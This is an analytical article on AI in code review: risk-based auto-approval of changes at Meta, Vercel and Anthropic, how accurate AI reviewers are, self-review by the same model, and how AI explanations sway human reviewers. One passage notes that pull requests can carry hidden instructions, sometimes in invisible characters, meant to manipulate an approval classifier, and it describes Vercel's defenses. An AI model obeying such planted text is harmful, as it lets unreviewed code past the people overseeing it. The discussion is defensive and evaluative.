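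RADAR's low incident rate does not show that it reviews code better than people do. In the table above, diffs that the model did not flag had less than a thirteenth of the incident rate of flagged ones, although nobody had reviewed any of them, because the model had separated safer diffs from riskier ones. RADAR selects much more strictly than that model and sends the hard cases to people. The diffs it handles could therefore cause far fewer incidents even if it caught a smaller share of faults than a human reviewer would.

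Meta's counting method may also exaggerate the difference. The rates are shares of all RADAR-reviewed diffs, 38% of which RADAR did not land. Some of those presumably landed after human review, but any that never landed could not be reverted. In the extreme case, where none of them landed and the comparison group included only landed diffs, the ratios would be about one half for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents.

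Meta could run a fair test by randomly sending some of the diffs that had passed every check to human reviewers before landing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs randomly. They come closest to answering the question in a footnote, where they report that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more relevant than the ratios, but the experts already knew what had gone wrong, and the paper does not report how many incidents they examined.

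Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs, and 26.31% of diffs passed the checks for shipping before human review. Adams and colleagues conclude that more diffs got through while safety remained stable. However, they give no approval rates from before the change, and the one-third and one-fiftieth figures cover all 535,290 diffs, not just those reviewed after the change.

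Combined figures like these can hide a large change in the incident rate. Suppose 80% of the diffs came before the threshold was relaxed and caused one incident per 100,000, and the rest caused three per 100,000. The combined rate would be 1.4, so a tripling would look like a 40% increase, and only someone who knew the earlier rate would notice even that. The evidence does not suggest that relaxing the threshold did harm, but it is too limited to show that doing so was safe.

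### Vercel's staged trial

Vercel, a web hosting company, tested a simpler system on a codebase that includes its marketing site, documentation and customer dashboards. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, a language model labels each pull request as high or low risk. The model must quote lines from the diff before choosing a label, and it chooses low if it finds no evidence of risk. Changes to payments, security or stored data are supposed to count as high risk, so the shipping fix would need a human reviewer. Whatever label the model chooses, a person must review any pull request that changes files with designated code owners or touches 100 or more files.

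Vercel introduced the system in three stages. For about three weeks, it labeled pull requests without acting on the labels and adjusted the model's instructions. It then showed engineers the labels and let them report mistakes. Finally, it let low-risk pull requests merge without human review. The company had decided beforehand to end the trial if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times its usual level), if release rollbacks tripled, or if engineers came to oppose the system.

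In the last stage, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review and none were reverted. Engineers chose to have another 513 reviewed, and two of those were reverted. This comparison is more informative than Meta's because both groups were low risk. But engineers may have asked for review when they were unsure about a change.

The difference could also be chance. At the reviewed group's rate of 0.39%, 671 changes would produce between two and three reverts on average, with about a 7% chance of none. Reverts are also an incomplete measure, because a small fault in a change that nobody read may go unnoticed for longer. The result supports skipping review for changes of this kind, since even Vercel's upper estimate of the revert rate for such changes is only 0.6%, but it can't show that human review adds nothing.

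The classifier missed some changes that should always get a reviewer, labeling 8% of security changes and 7% of those affecting data integrity as low risk. The code-owner rule may catch some of these. Pull requests can also contain text meant to manipulate the classifier. Vercel therefore removes invisible characters, which can carry hidden instructions, and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors.

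Vercel argues that mandatory review was already "theater" because 52% of reviews produced nothing. That figure is weak evidence, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a good change. More worryingly, people had approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes without comment. During the trial, the only rollback involving an incident was of a change the classifier had labeled high risk and a person had then approved. Vercel sells the AI services it used in the trial, so it has an interest in the result.

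### No person, one or two

The Claude Code team uses three tiers instead of two, requiring approval from zero, one or two people. According to Wang, the goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, without an increase in reverts or incidents. That one person can be the author, so a colleague may not have reviewed the change.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the team's process, reports that a person must always review changes to billing, the program that updates Claude Code, and the CI configuration, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team made its AI reviewer stop requesting changes after three rounds and ask the author to rethink the change. The team also turns each past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps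 a new prompt or model only if it improves the score on those tests.

From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts could still have risen. For example, if the team went from 1,000 merges and 20 reverts a month to 2,000 merges and 24 reverts, the reverted share would fall 40%, from 2% to 1.2%.

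Several things other than the tiers could explain the drop:

- Agents may be making smaller changes. If the team split 1,000 changes into 2,000 and the same 20 faults remained, the reverted share would halve without any improvement in the code.
- The team's tests and AI reviews may be catching more faults before a change merges.
- The team can turn off a faulty feature with a flag or correct it with a new change, and neither counts as a revert.
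- Newer models may write better code.

These explanations could all be true, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. It is also unclear how much human review declined during those months. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, online by June, already listed "Humans review everything" as the old practice and human review where domain expertise is important as the new one. The figures suggest that a team can merge far more code with less human review and keep reverts under control, at least if it has all these other safeguards. To measure the effect of the tiers, the team would have to compare similar changes with and without human approval over the same period.

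Anthropic has since turned the idea into a product. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published when the company launched its AI reviewer, stated that the tool would not approve pull requests, because "that's still a human call". Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that the company released a set of review agents in beta in November 2026. One part of the set, Claude Approvals, lets a team decide how many people must approve changes to each part of its code and where Claude may approve. A classifier's risk rating can be one of the conditions. A team can first run the policy in an observation mode that blocks nothing, much like the first stage of Vercel's trial.

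Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that such a policy can require less review than it seems to. If it requires one person, that person can be the author. A rule that lets Claude approve changes does not itself start a review, so Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor an AI has reviewed. To prevent this, teams have to add a condition that the AI review passes first.

### Whether a risk score helps the reviewer

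A risk score could also help reviewers of the remaining changes decide where to look hardest. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues tested this with a tool called Gherald. It gives separate scores for the change's author, the files and the individual functions, which reviewers may find more useful than a single number.

The author's score is higher for someone with less experience in the project, less recent activity and less familiarity with the files. The score for a file or function depends on its recent changes (c) and recent bugs (b), with older ones counting for less:

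risk = log(c + 2) × (b + 1) ÷ (c − b + 1)

For a file with eight recent changes and four bugs, the fraction is 5 ÷ 5, or 1. For a file with eight changes and one bug, it is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25, so the file with more bugs gets four times the score. When a change includes several files, Gherald averages their scores and compares the average with the scores of other changes from the previous six months.

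The researchers gave each of 48 participants three small changes from an open-source Java library. Two contained faults that the project's developers later found and fixed. Participants ranked the changes by risk and then looked for faults. Twenty-six of the participants had Gherald's scores.

| | With Gherald (26) | Without (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the true risk ranking (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.53 |
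| Average share of known faults found | 30% | 12% |
| Found at least one known fault | 13 people | 5 people |
| Known faults found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 |

The differences in ranking and in the share of faults found were statistically significant, but the difference in speed narrowly missed significance. These results are some of the better evidence that information about a change can help reviewers find more faults, not only make them more confident. Even with the tool, half of the participants found none of the known faults.

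The experiment has important limits. Yu, Cogo and colleagues had fewer than the 106 participants they wanted, and they used a one-sided test, which counts only an improvement as evidence. With a two-sided test, the p-value for faults found would rise from 0.03 to about 0.06. The participants were also new to the project, and people who know which files tend to break would probably learn less from the scores.

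The most important limit is that the researchers deliberately chose changes for which Gherald's scores matched the actual density of faults. They tested whether an accurate warning helps, and it seems to. A real tool will sometimes give a faulty change a low score, and reviewers might then read that change less carefully than they would without the tool. On Qt, another open-source project, a leading published model found only 17% of the faulty changes, and about half of its warnings were false.

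Agents could also distort the author's score. Gherald measures experience by comparing how many changes each author has submitted, so an agent that submits the most would look like the safest author in the project.

For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues asked 17 practitioners what they would want when an agent changes many files at once. The practitioners worried most about not knowing which parts to trust, because an agent presents all its code with the same confidence. The researchers and seven of the practitioners designed a tool with three levels. The first gives the reviewer an overview, such as a diagram or a guided explanation. The second shows a risk rating for each file and line, along with another AI's assessment. At the third, the reviewer goes through the code in "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that can be applied together without breaking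 the program.

The practitioners' design treats a change as riskier if people have rarely changed the file or line before, which is nearly the opposite of one of Gherald's assumptions. If two files have the same proportion of bugs, Gherald gives a higher score to the one with more recent changes. Both ideas are reasonable, since old code may be poorly understood and busy code may be unstable. But if nobody had touched the shipping rule for years, the practitioners' design would highlight a change to it and Gherald might not. A company should therefore test a risk score against its own past faults before showing it to reviewers.

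The three-level tool has not had such a test. Heander and colleagues showed a video of a prototype to 43 people, of whom 63% expected it to improve their merge decisions and 63% expected it to reduce their effort. Respondents rated the chunks highest. They had only seen a demonstration, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that the design changes reviewers' behavior.

In Vercel's trial on real work, reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6.3% before. The risk labels may have prompted them to look for security problems, but they also had about five pull requests a week to review instead of 13. The share of high-risk pull requests they approved without real review hardly changed (11.9%, compared with 12.4%).

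### Merging code that nobody else has read

The main argument for skipping human review is that reviewers have limited attention and spend much of it on changes that turn out to be harmless. At Vercel, the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9, and large high-risk changes got their first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7. Wang argues that teams should ask what could go wrong and which check is best at catching it, rather than whether a person read the code. For a change that deletes unused code, running the tests may well be a better check than a review by a tired colleague.

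That argument is weaker when companies remove human review because they don't have enough reviewers, since a backlog is not evidence that a particular change is safe without human review. Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized company whose management ordered teams to double their output with AI. The review load doubled too, and AI review largely replaced human review.

Automated checks can also share blind spots. All the reviewers in the Claude Code team's process are Claude, according to paddo, whose own setup adds a model from another company. In 51 cases where another model reviewed a change after Claude had, it found a serious bug in 29. These figures are rough because they come from one developer's logs, one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. Still, several reviews by the same model are probably less useful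 than the same number of independent reviews. A human reviewer can offer a different view, and may also know what the shop's sales team wanted.

The loss of shared knowledge is harder to measure than reverts. When a colleague reviews the shipping fix, she learns that the shop includes orders of exactly $50, which she can use when she later works on discounts. Adams and colleagues claim that the trade-off is currently worthwhile at Meta, because the diffs RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They mention a network analysis but don't include it in the paper. Their reasoning is plausible for dead code, since nobody learns much from its removal. It becomes less convincing each time a company relaxes the threshold, and they acknowledge that the balance may shift as automation expands.

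In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı (2026) proposes keeping people at key decision points, partly to preserve the team's understanding of its code. But requiring approval does not guarantee that anyone learns about the code. Vercel's engineers left no comments in 70% of their voluntary reviews of low-risk changes, and nobody measured what they remembered.

A colleague can also learn from a change by reviewing it after it has merged. RADAR already allows this for some human-authored diffs, which ship first and get a human review later. The change doesn't have to wait for a reviewer, and a second person still has a reason to read the code, but users may encounter a bug before the reviewer finds it. Deferred reviews also take as much time as ordinary ones and are easier to put off, so a team short of reviewers would have to set time aside for them.

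## AI reviewers that assist human reviewers

An AI may comment on the shipping fix before a colleague opens it. Its comments can alert her to faults she would otherwise miss, but they can also influence which parts of the code she reads closely.

### From diff to comments

Code Review, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, is a typical current design. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem, such as logic errors or security holes. A verification step then checks each suspected problem against the code's behavior to filter out false alarms. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity, and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.

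According to Anthropic's documentation, a finding is "important" if someone should fix it before the merge, a "nit" if it is minor, and "pre-existing" if the bug was there before the change. Readers can expand a section in each comment to see the reasoning. An agent that searches the surrounding code could also find problems outside the diff, which a colleague who read only the diff would miss. For example, the shop's cart page might have its own "more than 50" check, which tells customers how much more to spend.

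A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. By default, the tool looks for bugs that would break production and ignores formatting and missing tests. Teams can change this in an instruction file, for example by limiting the number of minor issues it reports. The findings don't block a merge unless a team sets that up itself.

Anthropic reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. The 54% seems to include the AI reviewer's own comments, so the increase does not show that people review more closely. It also doesn't measure the share of faults caught, because a comment can be wrong and a pull request with one useful comment may contain other faults.

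The company also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but it doesn't report how many findings they rate. If they rated only 5%, up to a fifth of the rated findings could have been marked incorrect.

### How many faults an AI reviewer finds

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI reviewers catch bugs, using 1,000 review tasks built from open-source projects. Each task is a pull request with a bug that people found and fixed before or after the merge. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

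The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2% of those found only afterward. Its catch rate for bugs that nobody has found yet is unknown. On private code from a large company, agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the project. Agents sometimes relied on misleading pull request descriptions. Even the best model ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

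Running several agents improved results by 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much. Prompting a single agent to explore more improved results by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Teams should probably try a better prompt before paying for more agents, although the researchers did not test Anthropic's product.

AI reviewers do worse when they have to accept or reject a patch that already passes its tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave 90 such patches to three Claude 5.5 models, each at three effort settings. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected 205 of 495 wrong patches (41%) and 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). The combination that caught the most wrong patches, Opus at high effort, still accepted 45% of them.

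That may understate how well the models did, because for 32 of the 55 distinct wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behavior that the failing test checked. The Opus reviews cost about nine cents each, so they don't show how well a $20 review by a team of agents would do. Two of the three researchers work on a product that uses AI review as a gate, so they had little reason to want such a poor result.

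### What happens when a person gets an AI review

An AI reviewer can find many faults without improving the final human review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 professional developers, one of whom had recently moved to graduate study. The researchers planted 48 faults, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, across 12 small programs. The developers began some reviews from scratch, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a complete list of the planted faults, which the researchers had written but presented as AI output.

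| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers with the GPT-4 review reported more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers, rating severity from 1 to 3, gave the planted faults an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional findings an average of 1.6. There was no statistically significant difference in the time developers took or in their confidence.

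The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers working alone found about half. If the AI and the developers had found faults independently, together they would have found about 71%:

1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 0.71

They found only about 50%. GPT-4 may have found mostly faults that people would have found anyway, or the developers may have searched less once they had its list. Tufano and colleagues favor the second explanation because developers with an AI review tended to comment on the lines it had flagged, although comments are an imperfect record of where developers looked.

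The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizable effect. From the reported standard error, I calculate that the GPT-4 review could have lowered a 50% catch rate to about 33% or raised it to about 66%.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and its prompt was a single sentence asking for a detailed review. There appears to be no replication with a model from 2025 or 2026, and Yang, He and colleagues still cited the experiment in October 2026 as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. Developers kept nearly all of the findings in the complete review, so with a more accurate AI the final review would probably report more real faults, even if the developer added nothing. But developers might still overlook whatever the AI missed.

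### Whether to read the code first

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's findings only after the human reviewer has reviewed the code. Their experiment doesn't test that order, because every AI review came at the start. They also describe an earlier 85-participant experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which seeing existing comments helped reviewers find specific types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Early comments can therefore help reviewers find the kind of problem the comments mention, even if they draw attention away from others.

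Developers seem to prefer getting the AI review first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which ten employees of WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, each reviewed two real pull requests. For one, the AI gave a summary and pointed out possible problems at the start, and for the other it only answered questions. Most participants preferred the first version, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, while some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well.

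The researchers collected opinions and did not measure how many faults participants found with each version, so the preferred version may not be the one that helps reviewers find the most faults. One participant worried about being "colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. This participant suggested a compromise in which the AI summarizes the change, the reviewer looks for problems, and the AI then adds any the reviewer missed.

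I think this compromise is the best option for risky code. The summary gives the reviewer context without a list of faults to anchor on, although a wrong summary could still mislead her. Reading the code before seeing the AI's findings takes more of her time, and she may report faults that the AI would have found anyway. For low-risk changes, it makes more sense for the author to fix the faults the AI finds before a colleague sees the code.

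Separate reviews also let a team estimate how many faults both reviewers missed. Suppose the person finds six faults, the AI finds eight, and four are the same. The AI found four of the person's six, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the faults, there are about 12 in total, of which the two reviewers found 10. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are easy for both to find. If the person sees the AI's list first, the team can't use the overlap to make this estimate.

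When AI review deals with routine bugs, human reviewers can spend more time on whether the change is a good idea. Some developers told Newman and colleagues that they already review this way when they trust the AI to deal with defects. Reviewers may also have more design questions to consider, since 56% of survey respondents thought authors now discuss designs less before submitting a pull request, while 15% disagreed.

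### Comments that developers act on

Companies often judge an AI reviewer by how many of its comments lead to a change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's reviewer. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* reports that code authors at OpenAI made changes in response to 52.7% of its comments. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) reports that developers at Beko, an appliance maker, resolved 73.8% of automated comments.

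The share can be much lower on public projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

This comparison makes the agents look worse than they were, because they made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673. By these figures, developers adopted about as many suggestions from agents (14,600) as from people (14,500). But they also had to deal with about 73,000 agent suggestions that they did not adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people.

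An AI suggestion may be useful even if the developer doesn't adopt it. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that someone had replied to. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24.0% the developer fixed the problem a different way. These proportions might differ for suggestions that nobody answered.

The share of comments acted on can also rise without the code improving. Suppose a change contains 20 faults. One tool posts 10 comments and 8 lead to fixes, while another posts 30 and 15 lead to fixes. The first tool's share is 80% and the second's is 50%, although the second led to nearly twice as many fixes. According to ZenML, OpenAI chose to have fewer false alarms over finding every bug. That is a sensible way to keep developers reading the comments, but it raises the share while letting more faults through.

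Another problem is that someone can mark a comment "resolved" without changing anything, or after fixing only part of the problem. Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less. A first fix rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version rejects both, but then an edit to a different function makes the original function accept zero again, while the comment remains marked as resolved.

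In Alenezi's test on artificial code histories, a rule that treated a comment as resolved once the commented line changed was wrong in 72.9% of cases where the problem remained. That figure depends on how Alenezi constructed the histories and is not an estimate for real projects. The result suggests that a tool should rerun a relevant test before it closes a comment, and again if the code the test depends on changes.

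If an agent wrote the code and also responds to the review comments, the share of suggestions accepted may measure little more than the agent's tendency to follow instructions. An agent that accepts every suggestion would give its reviewer a perfect score, even if some of the suggestions introduce bugs.

### When the same model writes and reviews

Nearly half of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organizations rely on agents to review their own code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the code. OpenAI's reviewer also shares a model with its code-writing agent, according to a talk by Trębacz (2025). A model that misunderstands something while writing code may misunderstand it again while reviewing.

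Self-review can still catch faults. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of code that the models had written and that a formal proof had shown to be vulnerable. Asked to look for security problems, the models identified 70 (79%). The models evidently had security knowledge that they had not used while writing the code. But the prompt specified what kind of problem to look for, which makes the task easier than an ordinary review.

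Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, compared self-review with review by another model on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
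| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 considerably improved the programs it had written, and Claude improved those same programs slightly more. Claude's own programs had only 10 failures to fix. Each model fixed three of them, but Claude broke three working programs and GPT-5.5 broke 13. Ten failures are too few to say much about whether a model has blind spots when it reviews its own code. Breaking working programs is less of a concern when the reviewer only comments and someone else decides whether to change the code.

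In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found stronger signs that different models notice different errors. The experiment used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had apparently written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%.

However, that combination did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also could not verify the original records of the same-model reviews. Because the errors were planted, the experiment did not test whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

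Having a model review its own work in a new session may not make it much more independent. In Song's data, reviewing without the conversation that produced the work raised F1, a combined score for catches and false alarms, from 27.1% to 28.6%, which was not a significant difference. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* uses a review prompt that describes the change as another engineer's work. That might make the model less likely to defend its own work, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge.

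I would choose the most accurate reviewer available, even if it is the model that wrote the code. For risky changes, I would add a different model if its false alarms are manageable. It is hard to tell from public records whether a change was reviewed independently or automatically by the same product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) recommends that tools record the products and model versions involved so that people can tell the difference.

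Even two very different models can miss the same fault if they rely on the same mistaken request. If the ticket for the shipping fix says "free delivery over $50", both may approve code that charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50. A human reviewer might ask whether an order of exactly $50 should also qualify. Human reviewers often ask such questions. In Zhong and colleagues' data, they sought to understand the change in 17% of their comments on agent-written code, whereas over 95% of AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements.

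## Written explanations and what they do to reviewers' judgment

An AI reviewer usually explains its comments on a fix in a few sentences, and the agent that wrote the fix describes it too. A human reviewer with ten other pull requests waiting may read these explanations more closely than the code. They will help her catch more faults if they make the faults easier to see, but she may miss more if the explanations only make the code sound right.

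### When checking is worth the effort

Most experiments have found that explanations don't reduce overreliance on AI, even though a bad reason ought to make people doubt the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, often without noticing, and not because they are gullible. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task itself, so people had no new reason to check.

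A simplified version of this trade-off is that a reviewer checks a change if

p × q × v > c

Here p is the chance that the change is wrong, q is the chance that checking reveals the error, v is the time she saves by finding it now, and c is the time the check takes. If p is 10%, q is 60% and v is two hours, a check is worth up to 7.2 minutes of her time. If an explanation cuts the check from ten minutes to five, she should start checking. But an explanation can also change her estimate of p. If it convinces her that only 2% of such changes are wrong, she will skip any check that takes longer than about a minute and a half, even if the true figure is still 10%.

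Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory with mazes. Online workers had to find the one real exit among four, and an AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Some workers saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would find the mistake.

Highlighting the route on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. It had no clear effect in medium mazes and made no difference in small ones, which people could easily solve themselves. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same kind of route but helped no more than no explanation. Workers also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as the theory predicts for a higher v.

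In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 workers who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Each saw only three wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people rarely accept a mistake they can see at a glance.

This is hard to copy in code review. A program can compare a route with the walls because the maze contains both. The shop's rule for orders of exactly $50 may not appear in the code, so a tool that reads only the code can't check whether the code follows it. Also, when the AI got a maze wrong, its route always contained the mistake, whereas an agent could write "free shipping now starts at $50" above a line that still requires more than $50. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos thinks developers have few explanation techniques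 that take much less work to check than the task itself, and she said, "Maybe we need to build some."

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Fok and Weld reviewed many experiments on AI advice and concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Language models mostly explain themselves in fluent paragraphs, which are closer to the written directions than to the highlighted route. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on how such paragraphs affect people. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw an AI's answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. The table compares answers with and without a paragraph of explanation:

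| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence when the AI was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the AI's justification when it was right (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 |
| Rating of the AI's justification when it was wrong (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 |

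Participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. That drop alone could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped people notice errors. Participants rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones.

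Explanations like these can still improve overall results if the AI is usually right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would raise participants' share of correct decisions from about 63% to 72%, because they would agree with it more often. A company that tracked only this figure would count the explanations as a success, although its reviewers would accept more of the AI's mistakes.

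Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. This fits the cost theory, since a contradiction makes an error easier to find. But the two groups of answers were to different questions, which may account for part of the gap.

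The participants were ordinary adults answering trivia, and they could consult only the links that came with some answers. A programmer knows more about her subject and can run the code, so she might do better.

### Programmers judging assertions

Some researchers have proposed that developers review short statements of what code must do, instead of all the code. An assertion is a line in a program that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. A postcondition is an assertion about a function's result. For the shipping rule, a postcondition could state that the delivery charge is zero whenever the total is $50 or more. This is quicker to read than the checkout code, and the computer can test every order against it. But a wrong assertion can let faulty code pass or reject code that works, so someone has to judge whether the assertion is right.

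In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Brun and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, up to ten tasks each. Each task showed a short function, a description of what it should do, and a postcondition written by a language model. Participants judged whether the postcondition was correct, assuming that the function itself was.

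They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. The hardest case involved a function that takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without duplicates. With the variables renamed, the incorrect assertion was:

```
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The assertion can reject a correct result, even though it appears to sort the shared items and make sure that each appears once. Suppose list a is [1, 1, 2] and list b is [1, 4], so the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion builds its own list from a. It keeps both 1s, because 1 is in b and appears once in the function's result, and it drops the 2. It then compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error. This happens because the last condition counts copies in the function's result instead of in the list that the assertion is building.

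Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct one for the same function recognized that it was right. These percentages are rough because only about 14 people, on average, judged each assertion. For a function about matching parentheses, 82% spotted the incorrect assertion but only 18% recognized the correct one, so a general tendency to say "correct" can't explain all the errors.

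Suppose developers with these averages reviewed 100 assertions, 10 of them wrong. They would accept about 5 wrong ones and 67 correct ones, so the share of wrong assertions among those they kept would fall only from 10% to 7%. They would also reject about 23 correct ones.

Participants were about equally confident in their correct and incorrect judgments, averaging about 4 out of 5 for both. Kaufman and colleagues also found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better. People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one. Taking longer may have helped them find the error, or they may have spent the extra time confirming an error they already suspected.

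### What comments added

In most tasks, Kaufman and colleagues included a comment explaining the assertion in plain English. They used four kinds. An exact comment matched the assertion, an over-specified comment added a requirement that the assertion lacked, an under-specified comment left a requirement out, and an incorrect comment did both. For the function that finds shared items, an under-specified comment described the results as sorted and present in both lists but omitted that they were unique.

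The researchers found no significant benefit from comments, even exact ones, though they had predicted that comments would help. Participants probably read the comments, since they took 105 to 115 seconds with one, depending on the kind, and 94 seconds without. An exact comment restates the assertion, including any mistake, so the reader still has to notice when it differs from what the function should do.

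Under-specified comments seem to have done harm. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with such a comment and 62.7% with none, yet their average confidence was higher with the comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). The increase in confidence was statistically significant. The drop in accuracy is less certain, because it was significant only in comparison with exact comments (p = 0.037) and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The combination is worrying because a model can easily write an incomplete comment, such as a summary of the shipping fix that leaves out what happens at exactly $50.

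To learn how people reached their judgments, the researchers had ten more developers think aloud through five tasks each. Of the 50 judgments, 11 were wrong, and in seven of those the developer had relied at least partly on intuition. In 18 of the 29 judgments that an assertion was incorrect, the developer had worked through a concrete case that would break it, mostly to confirm a suspicion. An explanation that supplied such a case might therefore help more than one that describes the assertion in words, although the experiment did not test this.

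Language models from 2023 wrote the assertions. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people would not necessarily be better at spotting the remaining ones, which may be harder to see. The functions were also short, and reviewers might do worse with assertions about code that spans several files.

### Explaining an AI reviewer's verdict

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to everyday review. Its 34 participants, about half of whom reported having a developer job, decided whether to accept nine real pull requests from a public collection of Python algorithms. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one. Participants saw three of these recommendations alone and three with a list of comments averaging 320 words. For the other three, they saw the comments and highlighted code that showed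 further explanations when they pointed at it.

| | Verdict only | With comments | With comments and inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
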